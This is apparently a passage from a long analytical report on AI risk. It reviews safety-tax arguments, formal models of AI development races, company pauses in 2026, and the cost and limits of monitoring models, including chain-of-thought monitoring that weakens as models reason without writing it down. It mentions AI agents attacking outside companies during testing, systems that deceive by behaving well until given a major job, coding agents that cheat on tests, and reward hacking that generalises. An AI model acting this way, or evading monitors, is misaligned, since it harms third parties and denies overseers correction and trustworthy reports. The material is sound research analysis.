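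They also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In their view, nobody can rank species or machines on a single scale of intelligence, and the property that matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People have become powerful through their tools, and AI is one more tool. They therefore compare AI with people using AI, and doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than such people.

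Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. MIRI expects AI to gain power as it becomes more capable, but Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent this with familiar engineering methods, including audits, monitoring, giving each system only the access it needs, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a limit.

This is a fair criticism of loose talk about intelligence, but it doesn't remove the worry. MIRI's argument requires only that a system be much better than people at science and strategy, whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale. And comparing AI with people who use AI assumes that their AI is on their side, which is the point in dispute.

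Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could test their view. They say AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which may count somewhat against the second prediction. But beating experts at persuasion wouldn't refute it unless the AI got people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to an earlier set of tests, in which people had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded.

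They prefer policies that build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Governments would fund research on risks, require reports of failures, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences where harm occurs. For example, they recommend countering AI-written phishing emails with better email filters and browser protections, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud.

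*AI as Normal Technology* opposes what it calls nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. If everyone depends on a few companies' models, a single flaw can affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper cautiously favors encouraging competition and open models instead. It acknowledges that this could make a superintelligence harder to control if one proved possible, so it recommends that governments be ready to change course. In slides with the same title, Narayanan restates the position and writes of preparing for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

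The events of 2026 fit this view in part. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July, the damage was small and people learned from it. But the attack happened during a test, before the deployment stage in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the danger to arise. AI can also spread very quickly inside the companies that build it. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams at OpenAI stopped holding office hours to troubleshoot researchers' problems, because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI's models can help build their successors even if hospitals and courts are slow to change. Still, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully required at least one human intervention.

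### How small the failures have to be

Developers can learn from releasing a system only if its failures are small enough to survive, and if people can notice them and correct the cause before a worse one happens. Release is a useful way to discover a fault that produces a hundred rude replies a day, but if the fault gives a hundred people a day a working recipe for a pathogen, release has caused the disaster that developers hoped to learn how to prevent.

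Narayanan and Kapoor argue that small failures will come first. A robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as fast as possible would be withdrawn long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument holds for obvious faults but is weaker for a system that behaves properly in minor jobs because it is waiting for a major one. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect developers to catch it by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to look for it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and say that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI in critical tasks too fast for regulators to react. Both exceptions would matter more in an arms race.

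Resilience can make the condition easier to meet, because a well-defended society may be able to manage a failure that would be catastrophic for a poorly defended one. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack that would close another for weeks. But defences take time to build, and they help less with a failure that nobody can reverse.

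## What safety costs, at any date and by any method

To build AGI carefully, a developer has to give up some time, money or capability. Researchers call this loss the safety tax or alignment tax. If some method of building AGI had no safety tax, everyone who used it could be careful without losing anything, and the danger would depend mainly on whether developers chose that method. The central claim therefore depends a good deal on whether such a method could exist.

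### Why every method has a trade-off

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks it couldn't. He argues that every route to AGI has settings that a developer can adjust towards safety or capability. He gives four examples.

- **Testing before release.** The staff, money and computers that a company uses for testing can't also be building the next model.
- **Human review.** A system that may carry out only plans that people understand and approve will work more slowly, and will miss good plans that nobody understands.
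- **Access to resources.** Money, extra computers and an unfiltered internet connection let a system do more, but they also let a misaligned system do more damage before anyone can stop it.
- **Laws and customs.** A system that interprets rules cautiously will avoid some harm, but will also refuse some actions that would have been very good.

These settings don't depend on how the system works inside, so even the safer designs have them. For example, somebody must choose the threshold at which LawZero's guardrail withholds an answer.

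Better engineering can reduce the trade-off but can't remove it. Suppose a system picks the most useful of 100 possible plans, and a safety rule forbids 30 of them. The best of the remaining 70 may be as useful as the best of the 100, but it can't be more useful. A better rule would forbid fewer safe, useful plans, but to forbid none of them it would have to distinguish safe plans from dangerous ones perfectly.

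Byrnes dislikes these settings because he expects some people to choose capability out of ambition, optimism or desperation, such as a parent whose child is dying of cancer. But he objects to rejecting a method just because it has such settings, since that would rule out every method if they all have them. He would instead ask how much safety costs, on a scale from 0%, where safety is free, to infinity, where people know how to build an unsafe AGI but not a safe one. He would reject a method with an infinite cost only if its safe version was also too weak to do superhuman safety research, because a safe version that could do this research might help people find a better method.

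A published assessment of Byrnes's argument says that a list of examples is usually a poor way to show that something is unavoidable, because the author may have picked convenient ones. It defends the list by saying that testing, review and access arise in any proposal, but adds that Byrnes asserts this more than he argues for it. It suggests a technique from computer science, where researchers often prove something impossible by trying to construct a counterexample and studying why they fail.

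A method would avoid the trade-off between safety and capability only if everyone agreed that no further precaution was worth taking. They might agree because precautions were useless, for instance because the system could deceive any test. But they would then have to decide whether to build or release it at all, which is the same trade-off on a larger scale. Or they might agree because they were all certain that the system was safe, which is very unlikely. It is therefore hard to see how any method could avoid the trade-off, though nobody can yet define "safety" and "capability" precisely enough to prove this.

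### Settings that outsiders can inspect

Koen Holtman replied to Byrnes that the size of the cost matters less than whether outsiders can check that developers are using a safety setting. A government or treaty can force developers to use one only if somebody can detect when they don't. Byrnes added this point to his essay but still thought the cost mattered. He argued that more people will pay a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, because at 80% it becomes worth hiring clever accountants or leaving the country. He expects enforcement of AGI rules to be imperfect too, so a low cost and a visible setting would reinforce each other.

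Some settings are easier to inspect than others. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but would struggle to tell whether the employees who approve an AI's plans have read them. OpenAI's perplexity scores might make another setting visible, which is how capable a company lets its pretrained models become. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft followed OpenAI by publishing a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and the same method of dividing text into tokens, so the two companies' scores are directly comparable. A regulator would still need enough access to repeat the measurements.

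### How the cost changes with capability

A single percentage also doesn't show how the investment needed for safety may change as systems improve. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) describes this with a curve. For each level of capability, the curve gives the investment that would keep the technology safe, as a percentage of the investment in capability. He measures both in a common unit, such as dollars or months of researchers' time.

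How the cost of safety changes over time depends on the problem. Some problems need to be solved only once, and the solution is then cheap to apply, as with fire-resistant building materials. Computer security requires continued spending because each advance in computing creates new ways to attack systems. Most technologies probably combine the two, with a large cost while people solve the main problem and a smaller ongoing cost afterward.

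How the cost of safety varies from stage to stage can matter more than the total. In the invented example below, a developer spends $100 million on capability at each of five stages and sets aside another $20 million for safety. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Stage | Safety spending needed, flat curve | Safety spending needed, peaked curve | Safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
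| 2 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 75 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

Both curves cost $100 million in total, or 20% of the spending on capability. With the flat curve, the developer always spends enough. With the peaked one it spends too much at four stages, but at stage 3 it has barely a quarter of what it needs, and one inadequately protected stage may be enough for a disaster. Saving the unspent money from the first two stages would help, but the developer would have only

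15 + 15 + 20 = $50 million,

so it would still be $25 million short.

If each stage lasts a year, the developer could stop capability work at stage 3 and keep spending on safety at the usual rate, which would close the gap in 15 months. If it also moved its capability budget to safety, it would spend $120 million a year on safety and close the gap in two and a half months. This assumes that money is what limits the safety work. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may be impossible to start before a certain level of capability, and that some may take time however much is spent.

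He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay for safety, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the cost eventually settles. Each curve also assumes a particular tolerance for risk, and a lower tolerance means a higher curve. For AI, the curves for different tolerances may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

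Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety spending to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. An early AGI, about as smart as a person, would find it hard to gain enough independent power to threaten humanity, particularly if AI companies were watching for attempts to do so. By the time of strong superintelligence, researchers and their AI systems would have had a lot of practice aligning dangerous systems. In between, AI may automate capabilities research much faster than safety research, partly because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. The required safety spending would then rise just as systems became dangerous. Automating safety research first would have the opposite effect.

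He isn't very confident about this. In explaining the later decline, he also assumes that methods developed on moderately superintelligent systems will work on stronger ones, which MIRI would dispute. If he is right about the peak, though, developers could make every sacrifice that safety requires for years without finding out whether they can make the most important one.

### What safety training costs

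The narrowest measurements concern how much capability a model loses in safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training,

where both scores come from the same tests of general ability. If a model's score falls from 80 to 77, the tax is three points. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a similar definition for reasoning but counts only losses, so if safety training improved the model's reasoning, the tax would be zero. That choice makes it impossible for the tax to be negative.

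*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead starts with models that already have safety training. It stops them from refusing requests by removing a single direction from their internal numbers, then compares each altered model with the original in several languages. Testing in several languages can reveal drawbacks of safety training that an English-only test would miss. But the altered models differ from models that never had safety training, so the comparison may miss other drawbacks.

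Part of the loss seems to come from clumsy training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines the usual technique, in which a model learns to imitate complete safe answers that it did not write. This changes even the parts of its answers that have nothing to do with safety, and so disturbs its general reasoning. The paper proposes training the model on its own answers instead, concentrating on the few tokens that matter for safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) takes a similar approach with only 100 harmful examples, less than 1% of the data that earlier methods used. It reports strong results on seven safety benchmarks, with minimal losses on five tests of general ability.

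Developers can also start alignment work during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data, which makes models better aligned with only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper counts the difficulty of adopting a technique as part of the tax, and its own technique needs no new algorithm.

These results are encouraging for the techniques they cover but are much weaker evidence about AGI, because a benchmark for refusing harmful requests doesn't test whether a very capable system would accept being shut down.

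### What monitoring and delay cost

OpenAI has published one of the few figures for the cost of monitoring models while they work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it extended its monitoring to far more of its training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

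OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. If that share were 40%, monitoring would add 8% to the total.

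The 20% would probably be higher if OpenAI used its most expensive investigators on everything. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* gives the general argument for using costly safeguards selectively. If an action costs 100 times as much with full protection, and only one action in 1,000 needs it, the total cost is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.1

times the original, an increase of about 10%. The same essay accepts that this fails if the danger is spread too widely across tasks. If 5% of actions needed full protection, the total would be almost six times the original. The developer also has to recognise the dangerous actions, which is hard if the system is trying to make them look routine.

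OpenAI's safety measures took time as well as computing power. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the estimate. It also wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

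OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the documented weeks the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers from other work. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. To place OpenAI on Cotton-Barratt's graph, we would also need to know how much it spent on capabilities.

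According to the same report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. This suggests that researchers would see taking the agents away, a stricter safeguard than monitoring, as a large loss. Monitoring may well be a smaller one. The comparison is rough, because the figure for monitoring is an engineering estimate and the 30% is an answer to a hypothetical question.

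Monitoring may become less effective as models improve. It relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what they write. Pachocki and colleagues call these imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way.

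A developer can regain some of this visibility by using a smaller model that reasons at length. Earlier OpenAI research, as described by the Russian business site Inc., found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. Byrnes has this kind of setting in mind, and the extra computing power required depends on the architecture as well as on how much the model can do.

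All these figures describe what companies have spent, whereas Cotton-Barratt's curve describes what they would need to spend. A company that pays 20% for monitoring may be paying too little, and nobody can tell from the amount alone.

### When safety work pays for itself

Some safety work makes a model more useful, so its cost can be negative. Customers don't want a coding agent that cheats on its tests or deletes their files. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the extreme example of a household robot that kills babies while it cleans. Nobody could sell such a robot, so the basic safety work that prevents this also makes the product profitable.

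*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing and safety, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other. The training results above fit this advice, as *SafeSteer* and *Alignment Pretraining* bring the loss of general ability close to zero. Neither shows that a safer model is more capable overall.

Byrnes's argument allows for negative costs. He grants that some testing makes a system more capable, because it helps developers understand what they have built. His point is that the amount of testing that is best for capability will be less than the amount that is best for safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *t* weeks of testing change the value of a model by

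8*t* − *t*² million dollars.

A company that cares only about money will test for four weeks and gain $16 million compared with no testing. If safety requires six weeks, the company still gains $12 million overall, but the last two weeks lose $4 million, and a company in a hurry will skip them. If safety requires ten weeks, the company loses $20 million overall.

Commercial motives can therefore lead developers to do a lot of safety work, but not to take the further precautions that safety requires when those don't improve the product. Precautions against rare disasters are likely to be of this kind. Customers notice bugs every day, but they may never notice that a developer has lowered the chance of losing control of its models from 2% to 1%.

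Safety work that is profitable for a developer can still leave the public worse off. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers accept more risk than is good for society because they don't bear all the losses from a disaster. Suppose a company will release any model with less than a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Its new model has an 8% chance, so the company holds it back until safety research lowers the chance to 4%. The research has halved the danger, but the public now faces a 4% risk from a model the company would otherwise not have released. Cheap safety work can therefore make AGI arrive sooner as well as make it safer.

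### What holds for every method

Byrnes's argument supports the part of the central claim about dates and methods. Somebody will have to decide how long to test the system, what it may access and when people must approve its actions, whatever kind of system it is and whenever it arrives. A developer could get these decisions wrong even if a precaution had no drawbacks.

How much difference the decisions make depends on how much developers must give up to make a system safe. If they had to give up almost nothing, most would probably choose safety, and the remaining danger would come mostly from mistakes and from people who didn't care. If no sacrifice were enough, as MIRI in effect believes is the case for present methods, careful developers would fail along with careless ones. Care matters most between these extremes, where developers can make a system much safer but have to give up something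 they want.

The costs measured so far fall in that middle range, but they come from models that are probably well below Cotton-Barratt's peak. The cost also depends on the date and the method. It rises with architectures that hide a model's reasoning and falls as training techniques improve. If AI automates capability research before safety research, an AGI built in 2030 could need far more safety spending than one built later with better tools. A developer that can pay for precautions in 2026 may be unable to do so a few model generations later, even if its intentions are just as good.

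## Whether competition makes developers accept more danger

A developer able to take a precaution may still skip it if the delay would let a rival get ahead. Several researchers have modelled such races mathematically, and they disagree about whether fear of disaster would slow developers down.

### The basic race

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

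The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A skilled team can take every precaution and still beat most rivals if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.1, the team that takes the fewest precautions will usually win.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is how much the teams dislike losing to one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

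Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. This could be true even of a company that knows its staff and budget well, since it may not know how hard AGI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, this has two effects.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ.
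- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The team loses ε/n.

Cutting safety pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The teams therefore keep cutting until se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

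Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they show how a race can make everyone worse off. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5, but either could raise its own expected payoff by cutting safety a little.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce their number (n) and building trust to reduce the enmity between them (e). They think the importance of capability relative to risk-taking (μ) depends mostly on the technology, so they would also favour lines of research in which recklessness gains little speed. The choice of method can therefore affect both how careful developers are willing to be and how safe the resulting system is.

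### Why it can be dangerous to know how rivals are doing

One might expect teams to take fewer risks if they knew where they stood. In this model they usually take more.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety Δ below the leader's. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It will overtake if

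s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore lowers its safety level to Δ/e, so that a rival no longer gains by overtaking it. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can take every precaution.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. Capable teams can then be careful, while weak ones take risks. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

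| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that don't know how close the race is can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so they have less reason to make one. Two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut will decide the race. Races with a clear leader are safer, but the added safety in those races can't make up for the added danger in close ones, because a team can't be more than completely safe.

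The last row is a partial exception. When the teams mind losing less, knowing everything is better for them than knowing only their own capability, because a team that knows its rival is far behind has no need to hurry.

AI companies know a lot about one another's released models, since they publish scores on the same tests. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, for example, begins with the model's places in public rankings. Keeping capabilities secret might reduce competitive pressure, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also keep rivals from building the trust they need to reach an agreement. Embedded evaluators might partly solve this problem if they reported whether a company was keeping its safety commitments without revealing how capable its next model was.

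### A disaster that deters nobody

In the model above, a disaster is no worse than a rival's success when e = 1. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that players wouldn't slow down at all even if they thought a disaster was much worse, though that would seem to give them a good reason to.

Tan's model has two players, one of whom deploys AGI first. AGI is worth V to the winner, costs I to build, and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

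leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that π = 0.8, V = 4, I = 1 and D = 20. Leading is worth 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8, and following is worth −4. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0, but leading is better than following by 2.2. If the disaster is ten times as bad (D = 200), leading is worth −37.8 and following −40, so the difference is the same.

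Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss. In the example, it runs from 1.25 to 6.25 when D is 20 and from 1.25 to 51.25 when D is 200, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without making players more cautious.

The prospect of disaster can even make players hurry. If a player believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's only with probability 0.7, the harm from a disaster, D, no longer cancels out. It adds D × (0.8 − 0.7) to the advantage of leading, or 2 when D is 20 and 20 when D is 200. Tan calls this the saviour premium and attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong.

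The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the player doesn't. If the rival instead deploys with probability q, waiting is worth −4q in the original example, so it beats leading if q is below 45%. When the disaster is ten times as bad, waiting is worth −40q and beats leading if q is below 94.5%. A worse disaster therefore deters players strongly if the rival might also hold back.

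Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way, in which a player assumes its rival will accelerate. That assumption may be realistic for the last weeks before AGI, when each side thinks the other is about to deploy, but it is less convincing for the years before, when rivals can watch each other and respond.

Tan proposes two ways to shrink the suicide region. The first is to require developers to deposit money before deploying, which they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Unlike the disaster, this loss would fall only on the leader, so it wouldn't cancel out. Fully solving the problem would take a deposit of 2D, which nobody could pay if D is the harm from human extinction, but a smaller deposit would help. The second is for the winner to share the prize. In the example with D = 20, the follower would need about 44% of it.

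### When countries would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about countries. The team is mostly from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and so has a stake in the result. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each of which either pauses or races. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Unlike in Tan's model, a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely, because the risk depends on whether the winner paused or raced.

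There are four possible outcomes. The figures below come from the paper's formulas, with a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) and little technological uncertainty.

- In "Preemption", both states race. Evenly matched states do this if C is below about 1.6.
- In "Trust", each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. For evenly matched states, C is then between about 1.6 and 8.9.
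- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. Above 8.9, evenly matched states do so without needing to trust each other.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. For example, suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike, and C is 2. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the laggard considers that worth the risk.

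This model adds the possibility that a government understands the danger and wants a pause, but still races because it doesn't trust its rival. The remedy in that case is an agreement that lets each side check the other's compliance, since both are already convinced of the risk.

The states are more willing to pause if losing is less bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two limits for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater technological uncertainty also makes them more willing to pause, much as ignorance made the teams safer in the earlier model.

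A column in The New Indian Express uses the model to criticise Amodei's September essay, which it calls a "Subversion document". The column says he wants the leader to slow down and expects export controls on chips to stop China from catching up, while the model implies that the laggard stops only when it fears catastrophe more. The column is right about the laggard's incentives. In the example, a larger lead even makes the laggard slightly less willing to pause.

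But a larger lead also makes the laggard less likely to win. If the larger lead raises the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 98%, a racing laggard beats the paused leader only about 8% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from roughly 6% to 1%. So if the model is right, export controls would make the race less dangerous, though they wouldn't stop it.

The result has three weaknesses as a case for a moratorium. A state that pauses in this model can still win, so "pausing" is closer to developing superintelligence very carefully than to giving it up. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the contest happens once and ends when somebody wins, but a real loser might still build its own superintelligence. Finally, the 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which 38–51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

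They argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, and point to expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This shows that governments have heard about the danger, but it is weak evidence that any would give up a lead because of it. The American government's stated aim of winning the race suggests otherwise.

### What people did in an experimental race

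All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people played. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff.

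| Points for the player | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

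Even in the 90% group, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, they would tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and finish with 110.4 points, but would have a 10% chance of losing those points.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

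Unplanned analyses suggest that players copied their rivals. When a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. A different regression, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

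The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Being ahead had no such effect if the player's own last choice had been Unsafe.

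The experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival. To test that, some participants would have to develop the technology alone, with the same risks and rewards. The experiment is also a poor imitation of the danger from AGI, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Unlike the players, real companies also have regulators, employees and reputations to think about.

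Even so, the copying suggests that players respond to what a rival has just done, which the one-shot models leave out. If companies do the same, a single one can lower standards across an industry by being careless or raise them by being careful. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on a careful company raising them.

### What AI companies have done

The clearest sign that competition affects safety commitments came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading developer in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly when everyone's capabilities are known, because its level of safety depends on how far ahead it is.

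The record of the Chinese company DeepSeek is harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests in the documentation. DeepSeek said the model was slightly behind the best American ones, so it may have skipped tests to save time. But it may also have run tests without publishing them, or thought them unnecessary for reasons unrelated to competition. Transformer considers it unlikely that V3.2 was dangerous.

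The omission still mattered, because anyone could download the model. A developer can't recall a downloaded model if somebody later finds a dangerous ability in it, and users can easily remove its safeguards. Transformer adds that DeepSeek's conduct gives American companies a stronger argument for neglecting safety too, since they can say that dangerous models will exist anyway. The players in the experiment responded similarly to careless rivals.

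Google's launch of Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 shows that a company may keep releasing models while a competitor pauses. Anthropic announced the same month that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced one introduced on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

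This is evidence of speed, not of lower safety standards. According to The Free Press Journal, Google says Neon has the same protection against severe misuse as Carbon, its model for the hardest projects. Neon is also cheaper than Carbon and close to it in ability, so it may have added little risk.

The voluntary pauses of 2026 are evidence against the most pessimistic models. OpenAI stopped some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused in November, 11 days after its shares began trading, when investors were watching closely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that the pause had led to "costly delays". Two leading companies slowed down after a limited incident in July, whereas Tan predicts that a limited disaster won't slow a race, because the winner would still take everything.

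Part of the explanation may be that the harm was not shared equally. A company whose agents break into another firm can expect investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity that its rivals escape. These harms to one company don't cancel out, so Tan's own reasoning about deposits suggests that they should make it more careful.

The New Indian Express reports a stronger version of this idea from David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump. He argues that liability already makes companies pay for misalignment, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. Two chief executives added that customers would abandon misaligned agents. But according to the column, OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, whom customers' choices don't protect, and liability applies only after the harm.

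Companies that are behind also have a reason to resist rules that apply to everyone. According to the same column, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the President in August to stop a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. If this is accurate, it resembles Subversion, in which the leader is willing to slow down but its pursuers are not. The three executives may also be right that the regulator would entrench those laboratories.

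The models leave out much of how companies compete now. A company that comes second usually keeps its customers, and some safety work improves its products. It can also take a small precaution, whereas the states in the KU Leuven model must either pause completely or race. A company that delays a model by a few weeks may lose some sales and a place in the rankings, but it can recover both with its next model. Letting a rival build AGI first would be a much larger loss. The companies' pauses therefore show that they will give up something for safety when they can still catch up, but are weak evidence of what they would do if they thought the next model would decide the race.

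## Whether early failures can be corrected later

A developer that skips a precaution to keep up with its rivals may intend to fix any problems afterwards. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether early choices and faults can lock in, meaning that they become very hard or impossible to reverse. Carelessness now leads to little more than repair work if people can always repair an AI system later, but if some faults lock in, the care that developers take with early systems affects everything they build afterwards.

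A fault could become permanent in a model that continues training, in the later models it helps build, in a technology or institution that many people depend on, or in the world at large. MIRI's premise that people get only one attempt at superintelligence describes the extreme case, in which a fault leaves nobody to repair it, but smaller faults could become permanent much earlier.

### Faults that survive further training

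Each stage of training starts from the weights produced by the previous stage, so a bad habit learned early can shape what the model learns next. Reward hacking seems to be such a habit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it "highly generalizable", because models that learn to cheat on one kind of task often misbehave on others.

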